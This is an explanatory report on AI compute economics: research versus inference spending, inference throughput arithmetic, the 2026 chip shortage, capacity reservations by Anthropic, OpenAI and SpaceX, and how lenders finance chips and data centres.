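Companies are still making larger models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that also covers competitors. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had one trillion a year earlier. The increase is evidence that Moonshot thought a larger model was worth paying for, but it doesn't measure the return.

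### Most research computing happens outside the final run

The run that produces a released model is the last step of a much longer process. Before it, researchers test ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at larger scales (since many improvements disappear as models grow), generate artificial training data, and train models that the company never releases. The study by Khatri and colleagues, a small example, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about four times as many as its largest single run.

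Denain and Wu estimated how much of the total goes to final runs at three companies. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from the companies' stock listing documents and calculated the cost of the released models with the formula above.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and training computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
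| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure is particularly uncertain because a single video model accounts for a large part of it. Without that model, the share is about 12%. The table also measures spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

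If the pattern still holds, much of a new site's value to a research team comes from running more experiments at once. A hundred separate experiments can use a site ten times larger without coordination across all of it, while a single run benefits from the added size only if the whole site can work on it together.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their computing

Anthropic filed for a public share listing on 26 October 2026. Its computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development, and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. By that estimate, serving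 cost less than about $3 billion, while revenue was $16.3 billion.

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* cites an 85% margin from the filing, which is consistent with this. If that is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, serving them cost $2.4 billion, or 27% of the computing bill.

The balance seems to have moved towards research. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at $4.1 billion for research and training and about $2.7 billion for inference, so inference took about 40% of the total. The comparison is rough because both figures rest on reports in The Information, and the inference figure is derived from a reported gross margin of 40%. But Anthropic's revenue was 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year before, while its computing bill was less than four times higher, so inference costs would have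 had to grow much more slowly than sales.

| Company and period | Total computing bill | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 74% | about 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | most | less than a third |

The OpenAI row takes the $5 billion for research from Denain and Wu and the total cloud bill from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and it assumes that the rest of the bill went to serving. OpenAI's cloud bill rose to $16.3 billion in 2025, but the total doesn't separate research from serving. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes the company's income statement for that year, with $34 billion of costs and close to half of that paid to Microsoft, but this doesn't give the split either. The best evidence on OpenAI's split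 is therefore two years old, from a time when it had far fewer users.

The larger of the two training runs calculated above would cost $5 billion to $11 billion at Denain and Wu's prices. Anthropic's entire computing bill for half a year is in the middle of that range. Even a company of Anthropic's size would have to give up most of its other research or find much more money to do such a run at these prices.

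### Does the company with the most chips win?

Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) calls computing capacity "the currency of the AI race" and the factor most likely to decide who wins it. One reason is that customers switch to whichever model is best. Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after each release, according to Sacra. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second but only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with competitors', though he also mentions claims that customers use less in the summer. If a few months' lead is worth billions of dollars in sales, finishing a training run sooner is also very valuable.

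More chips also speed up research, which may matter more as AI systems do more of the research themselves. An AI agent that designs and runs experiments needs chips for its own reasoning as well as for the experiments. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors without it.

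Chips help with hiring and fundraising as well. When Meta recruited researchers in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI has told investors that it has more computing capacity than Anthropic, Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

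Better algorithms weaken the case for more chips. At the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, a company with a tenth of the leader's computation could match the leader's current model in a little over two years through better methods alone. But the leader can use better methods too, so they don't close the gap by themselves. Efficiency also makes each chip more productive, which can increase demand for chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs are falling across the industry, but usage is rising so much faster that total spending still climbs.

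Copying is a more serious problem for the leader. Followers can skip many expensive experiments by learning from publications, rumours or the leading models themselves. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research computing as MiniMax and about 23 times as much as Z.ai. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments and therefore put a larger share of their spending into final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

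Anthropic is the best example of a company that did well with fewer chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had somewhat more than a million. Anthropic's cloud bill that year was 42% of OpenAI's. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) reports that its finance chief calls Anthropic the most efficient user of computing among the leading developers, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. SpaceXAI, by contrast, built two of the largest sites in the world and then rented all of one and part of the other to Anthropic.

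Having the most chips doesn't guarantee the best position, but Anthropic has kept expanding even though it succeeded while small. It agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total cloud bill for 2025. Its computing spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. By November 2026 it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion. Some of that capacity is for customers, so the spending doesn't show how much Anthropic expects to gain from larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that a company with a fixed number of chips could still do research and train new models. It would fall behind only if its competitors kept adding chips and those chips still led to better models.

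## Why serving users needs more chips

A company can fit its research to the chips it has, but it can't decide how many requests customers send, or when. AI computing researcher Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, companies need close to 100 times as much computing.

### From prompt to answer

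A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each one in memory, in the key-value cache. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache to avoid reprocessing the prompt for each new token.

The bottleneck in prefill is arithmetic speed, because the chips load each parameter from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. In decoding, the chips have to load the parameters again for every new token, so memory speed is the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the times for Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model with one trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the parameters take 500 gigabytes. The rack reads 576 terabytes per second from memory, so one pass through the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds. The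 arithmetic for one user's next token takes less than a thousandth of that time.

One pass can serve many users, so servers group requests into batches. Suppose that each of B users sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens. If the chips ran at their theoretical peak, the whole batch would take about this many milliseconds:

Time = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B)

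Each user needs 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. Reading the parameters about 1,000 times takes 869 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and reading each user's cache adds 0.5 milliseconds. The rack can do the arithmetic for new prompts while it reads memory for decoding, so the larger of the two totals determines how long the work takes.

| Users in the batch | Time for the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
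|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to about 870 users, each extra user adds little time, so the rack's total output rises. Beyond that, extra users slow every answer without raising output, and producing more requires another rack. Real services are much slower than the speeds in the table. In May 2026, the leading models wrote about 30 to 60 tokens per second for each user. The first row also understates the rack's speed with a single user, since Kimi uses only some of its parameters for each token and the rack could skip most of the others.

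Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks all the guesses in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

A company needs enough chips for its busiest hours, which come when most of its customers are awake. Training can run at any time, and Axios reports that Anthropic schedules it around the peak.

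### Why agents use so much chip time

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and checking the results. At each step the model receives the record of the session so far, so the prompt keeps growing. According to data Epoch AI cites from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the average request has about 6,000 input tokens. The average for coding agents is about 25,000, and long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

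To estimate the effect on capacity, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. Chipmakers had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The last column divides the number of chips by their total output.

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second, all 3.4 million chips | Chip time for a 1,000-token answer |
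|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 0.17 s |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 0.57 s |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 6.8 s |

The longest prompt is 16 times as long as the shortest, but its answer takes 40 times as much chip time. Some of the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones, grows with the square of the length, so in prefill it takes 256 times as much arithmetic. Batching also helps less with long prompts. With 25,000-token prompts, a rack reaches its maximum output at about 130 users instead of 870.

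Epoch AI treats each request as new, which overstates the computing needed for some agent sessions. A provider can keep the cache between steps and process only the tokens the agent has added. But the chips still have to read the whole cache for every token they generate, and a single task can involve many requests.

These estimates already allow for some inefficiency. Epoch AI compared its formulas with SemiAnalysis's published data on 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The formulas fit the data best when chips were assumed to reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This correction lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack, with short prompts, from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because the fastest benchmark runs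 used much less than a full rack.

### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, as companies install more and better chips. It had no direct measure of demand and used several substitutes:

| Measure | Tokens per second | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.2 billion | input and output on all its platforms |
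| All providers, estimated by Exponential View | 5 billion | input and output |
| Possible demand from software engineers | 200 million to 4 billion | output only |

Both Google's total and the worldwide total had been growing about tenfold a year. The range for engineers is hypothetical and assumes that everyone who programs with AI daily, about 14 million people, uses it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The high end is based on a reported limit of $300 of tokens a day for some Apple engineers, most of whom probably use much less.

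Whether chip supply can meet demand depends heavily on prompt length. If every request had eight input tokens for each output token, worldwide demand would include about 560 million output tokens per second. The chips in Epoch AI's calculation could produce 36 times as many. With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, that surplus would last a little over three years. For agents with 128,000-token prompts, the engineers' possible demand ranges from less than half the supply to eight times the supply. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near, particularly for long agent sessions.

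This conclusion is uncertain, partly because Google and the other providers counted tokens they had actually served, which can't exceed what the available chips can produce. If the number served grew tenfold while the capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, companies must have made up the difference in other ways, perhaps with smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle. Epoch AI doesn't know the size of the models behind these tokens, so it can't tell how much extra chip time they needed.

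Kimi K2.6 is probably also much smaller than the best models of its time. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for it, while OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. The same chips would produce fewer tokens if they served a larger model.

The calculation also assumes that every GB200 and GB300 serves users, although companies need chips for research too. At Anthropic, serving users made up less than a third of the computing bill in the first half of 2026. But the calculation also leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing capacity. If a third of all chips served users, and the other types of chips worked as well as the GB200 and GB300, these two corrections would nearly cancel out.

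Epoch AI estimated demand at current prices. Prices changed a good deal over the period, and lower prices may explain part of the tenfold growth. A price increase would slow that growth.

### Signs of a shortage in 2026

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak times, which ran from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. *The great compute crunch* reports that frequent outages drove some business customers to competitors. When Anthropic tightened its limits, OpenAI said it would double its own.

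OpenAI was short of capacity too. It dropped its video generator, Sora, partly to free up chips, while four million developers a week were using its programming agent, Codex. It also set daily limits for subscribers to its Plus plan. Google had restricted free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand in November 2025.

Subscription limits do not necessarily indicate a chip shortage. Heim points out that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so a flat monthly price can lose money even when chips are plentiful. The outages and the end of Sora are harder to explain by pricing alone.

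Rental prices are a check that doesn't depend on any one company's plans. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, still rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is close to the top of the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu used for spending in 2024 and 2025, even though older chips normally become cheaper as better ones arrive. The B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times as much as the H100 for about 2.5 times the peak speed.

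These prices are only approximate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, one index of transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The November article reports that the H200's price rose 14.7% in a single week, to $6.88, but doesn't identify the index it used. The H200 is essentially an H100 with larger and faster memory. A premium makes sense because memory speed limits decoding, but a price more than twice as high may partly reflect a small number of rentals.

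Executives have described a shortage for almost two years, and Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, collected some of their statements. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "out of GPUs". A month later, Oracle's Safra Catz said it was turning customers away or asking them to wait. By October, Microsoft's Satya Nadella worried about having chips in storage with no finished building to plug them into. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the company to be short of capacity for the rest of its financial year (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Intel's head, Lip-Bu Tan, said he saw no relief until 2028.

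In July, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expected capacity across the industry to stay tight for the foreseeable future. Executives who want investors to accept record spending have a reason to say this, so their purchases are better evidence. OpenAI was still adding capacity in November. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports an agreement for 457 MW of AMD chips over six years.

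### Spare capacity, efficiency and prices

On 1 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to sell computing capacity it didn't need. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) took this as a sign that too few people were using Meta's own models. Investors seem to have expected the extra supply to hurt companies that rent out AI chips. CoreWeave's shares fell 13.9% that day and Nebius's fell 17%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026).

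Zuckerberg confirmed a week later that Meta was considering the business, but he disputed that demand was weak. TechRadar quotes him as saying that outside companies ask "almost every week" for access to Meta's models or for computing capacity, and offer more for the capacity than Meta paid. Meta was still one of the largest customers of the companies whose shares had fallen (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). On the July call, an analyst asked why Meta was buying capacity while considering selling it. Zuckerberg said Meta had many valuable uses of its own for the capacity and expected higher profit margins from selling AI services than from renting out chips.

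SpaceX offers a clearer case, because it already rents out capacity it bought for its own models. Besides Anthropic, its customers include Google, which pays $920 million a month, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*. Google has its own TPUs and cloud business, so paying a competitor about $11 billion a year is strong evidence that it was short of chips. Because one company can have more chips than its own customers need while others have too few, Meta's plan is better evidence of how popular its models are than of total demand.

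Efficiency is a better argument against a lasting shortage. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched GPT-5's August 2025 score on Epoch AI's index of model abilities. If smaller models keep catching up this quickly, companies can move much of today's work to them and keep the largest models for jobs that justify the cost. Epoch AI thinks such a shift may already have enabled the tenfold growth in tokens. But cheaper tokens also make new uses worthwhile, and customers with difficult tasks may still want the newest model.

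High enough prices could also end a shortage, because some customers would use less or switch to a smaller model. Heim said in the spring that AI companies preferred usage limits because they let everyone keep some access, but he expected prices to rise eventually. Epoch AI and Tunguz also expected increases.

OpenAI, by contrast, has since cut prices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits these "aggressive price cuts", along with new models and agents, for the company's recovery in the third quarter. OpenAI could probably serve more customers by then, since it would otherwise have had little reason to cut prices. The extra capacity may have come from new chips, more efficient models or both. High rental prices in late November suggest that chips were still scarce across the market. The evidence for a shortage is strongest for Anthropic in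 the spring, and by autumn the situation varied by company.

### From capacity to revenue

For a company that sells AI by the token, the link between chips and revenue looks like this:

Revenue = chip-hours for serving × tokens per chip-hour × share sold × price per token

More chips raise a company's revenue almost directly when it is turning customers away, but otherwise they only lower the share of its capacity that it sells. The company has to choose that capacity, often through multi-year contracts, before it knows whether demand will exceed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and that he would rather lose some customers for a while than risk bankruptcy.

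Revenue and spending on computing have grown together at OpenAI and Anthropic. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue. The other figures, cloud bills and results, come from the discussion of research spending. Anthropic's early 2025 revenue is calculated from its 14-fold growth.

| Company and period | Revenue | Computing bill | Revenue per dollar of computing |
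|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.54 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.80 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | about $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.50 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.82 |

The table is not enough to conclude that the chips produced the revenue. Growing sales also help a company pay for more chips and persuade investors to fund them. A better model can increase both revenue and chip purchases, because it attracts customers and the company needs chips to serve them. Almost any two quantities that grow this fast will appear related. Much of the computing in the table also went to research, which brings in revenue later, if at all.

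The last column shows that revenue is only loosely related to spending on computing. Anthropic earned more than three times as much per dollar of computing in 2026 as in 2025. Part of the increase may come from higher utilisation, more efficient models or customers who pay more, rather than from more chips.

A stronger test would be to look at what happens when a company short of chips suddenly gets more. Anthropic came close to this in May 2026, when it agreed to use all of Colossus 1, but its revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. This suggests that capacity wasn't the only thing holding Anthropic back, though growth might have slowed even more without the chips. OpenAI's growth picked up in the same quarter, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes to demand for its newer models and business products.

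OpenAI assumes that more computing capacity will bring in more revenue. It projects that revenue will rise tenfold by 2030 while it spends $856 billion on computing, according to Shilov (2026), in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The company expects to use up that $278 billion in cash by the end of 2030.

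## How AI companies reserve capacity and who pays for it

Data centre builders want a firm promise of payment before they spend money on buildings and chips. AI companies therefore have to reserve capacity before they know how much demand there will be, and they often have to pay for it even if it goes unused.

### Buying too little or too much

Suppose a company must decide now how much capacity to have in two years. Demand could be 1, 2 or 4 GW, and each is equally likely. A gigawatt costs $12 billion a year whether or not the company uses it, and a gigawatt in use brings in $20 billion:

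Yearly profit = $20 billion × (the smaller of capacity and demand) − $12 billion × capacity

| Capacity ordered | Profit if demand is 1 GW | If demand is 2 GW | If demand is 4 GW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| 2 GW | −$4 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 4 GW | −$28 billion | −$8 billion | $32 billion | −$1.3 billion |

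The revenue figure is invented, but the cost is realistic. Forkast reports that Anthropic will pay $10 billion over six years for 133 MW in Norway, or $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year. OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill works out to about $13 billion per gigawatt of its average capacity that year.

If the company orders 1 GW and demand is 4 GW, it still makes a profit, but it turns away three-quarters of its customers, and some will never come back. If it orders 4 GW and demand is 1 GW, it loses $28 billion in a year, and the contract may have several years left.

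At these prices, an extra gigawatt raises average profit only if the chance of using it is above 60% (12 divided by 20), so the company should order enough for the 40th percentile of possible demand. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This would maximize average profit only if an unused gigawatt cost nine times as much as the profit lost on a missing one. His caution makes more sense given his fear of bankruptcy, a risk that average profit doesn't measure.

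Anthropic ordered too little capacity and then bought so much more at short notice that it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic also risks reserving more capacity than its customers will use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales, while its purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November.

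### Who owns the chips and who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, while Google and Meta own most of theirs. The table gives Epoch AI's tentative estimates for the end of 2025.

| Company | H100-equivalents | Owned or rented |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.9 GW) | rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more (1.4 GW) | rented |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 0.6–0.7 million | mostly owned |
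| Google | about 5 million, with slightly under half for its AI lab, DeepMind | owned |
| Meta | 2.3 million, shared between its AI lab and its advertising and feeds | mostly owned |

OpenAI published its own power figure. Anthropic's figure comes from an internal OpenAI memo, and OpenAI, as a competitor, may have had reasons to guess low. The totals for Google and Meta include chips they had bought but not yet switched on.

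OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI capacity, and all five companies combined probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, and other kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems.

The two companies' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than the world each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9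 months*.

### What Anthropic has reserved

Anthropic's reservations are the best documented because it had to publish its contracts when it listed its shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Most of the capacities below come from press reports and investor material, and they may not match the contracts exactly.

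| Supplier | Amount | Period | Reported capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | about 3.5 GW of TPUs, made with Broadcom, from 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | up to 5 GW, with 1 GW planned for 2026 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | about 1 GW |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | no figure in GW; full delivery expected in December 2026 |
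| Lambda and Nscale | about $80 billion | six years | at least 460 MW |

The Google and Amazon capacity figures are from inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at either company, it pays the difference. Anthropic can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract only for capacity Microsoft has failed to deliver.

Anthropic's cloud suppliers Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also its competitors, investors and customers. Anthropic warns in its filing that they could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This has partly happened already. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on a draft of the filing, reports that Anthropic had asked its cloud suppliers for more capacity than they would provide. Anthropic has since started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land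 and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing. Rent under these five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic also has a twenty-year lease on about 401 MW in Kentucky, which the developer TeraWulf is due to deliver in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Published totals for these commitments vary widely. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛* summarises a September 2026 count by The Information, which found at least 14.8 GW and up to $517 billion in deals signed since the previous October. The total in Anthropic's filing was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later. New deals explain part of the increase, and the counts probably also include different kinds of lease. The largest total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of further computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments,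 $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Including the 1–2 GW it had secured earlier, Anthropic had reserved about 16 GW by September, but forecasts that Epoch AI cites put its working capacity at 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. Consistent with this, only $70.7 billion, or 8% of the $900.9 billion, is due in the year after September 2026. About half is due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

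### OpenAI's target of 30 GW

OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030, according to 龙. That is nearly twice the combined 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, although OpenAI's figure may also include cooling. In August, OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on computing by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion. Shilov reported a higher projection of $856 billion.

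OpenAI's target of 30 GW at the end of 2030 requires a slower growth rate than it has already achieved. Its capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW, and would now need to grow about 1.7 times a year. OpenAI also expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity would then need to grow only about 1.4 times a year. But OpenAI would have to add about 6 GW a year, compared with 1.3 GW in 2025.

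OpenAI has contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, among others. Since it has not published a prospectus like Anthropic's, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 30 GW is under contract rather than only planned.

### How fast spending on computing grows

Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill. If both growth rates continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in spending around the end of 2027.

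Anthropic's contracts don't yet cover that much growth. If growth continued at four times a year, its computing bill would be about $100 billion for the 12 months after September 2026, compared with the $70.7 billion due on existing commitments. Either growth will slow or Anthropic will have to find more capacity at short notice.

### Why SpaceX rents its chips to competitors

SpaceX trains its own models, but it has also become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which draws on the two companies' filings, reports a June 2026 price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at both Colossus sites, or about $5.30 an hour per GPU. By October, the agreed price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the agreed capacity. That is about $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic would spend on all its computing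 in a year at its third-quarter rate.

SpaceX's share-listing document described its deal with Anthropic as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). Technical problems may explain why the capacity was idle. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. These problems would have mattered less to Anthropic, which could use the site separately.

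The rent has also become a large part of SpaceX's revenue. One customer, which SpaceX calls Customer B and Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing that quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied most of it.

Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, pays $150 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. With Anthropic paying its full rate, the three customers would pay about $50 billion a year in total. SpaceX has forecast $300 billion to $500 billion in revenue from AI infrastructure once it has 10 GW running.

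Renting also gives SpaceX flexibility. After the initial months, either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily pass the chips to other customers or use them for its own models. The notice period makes the headline figure of $120.5 billion much less certain. The periods without a right to cancel end in January and March 2027, so both agreements could be over by the end of May. From December until then, Anthropic would pay at most about $19 billion. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can leave on similar terms from 2027.

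### How lenders paid for $34.5 billion of Google chips

A reservation is a promise to pay later, but somebody has to buy the chips now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic obtained more than 1 GW of Google TPUs without buying them:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this purpose.
2. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo promised to lend that company $34.5 billion.
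3. The company borrows the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, buys racks of TPUs as they become ready, and owns them.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which designs the TPUs with Google, can take over the lease or arrange for the sale of the racks. It then covers what senior lenders are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

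Keeping the racks, the lease and the debt in one company lets lenders see exactly what they are lending against. It also limits how much Broadcom can owe. The loans fall into three groups, which differ in how safe they are:

| Group | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes | before B |
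| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | last |

For example, suppose Anthropic defaulted with $20 billion of A loans and $4.5 billion of B loans outstanding, and the racks sold for $12 billion. The A lenders would get all of that money, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $8 billion. The B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $22 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get $2 billion.

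Paying 5.75% instead of 8.5% saves $660 million a year on the full A2 loan. Broadcom accounts for only part of this saving, because A2 lenders are also paid first from a sale. The B loan is the better test of Anthropic's own credit, because investors lent $4.5 billion with only Anthropic's payments and the racks as security.

### Five loans for the buildings

Separate companies borrowed about $15.2 billion for five data centres to house the chips. Each company builds and owns a data centre, then leases it to Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic.

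| Project | IT power | Loan | Loan per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
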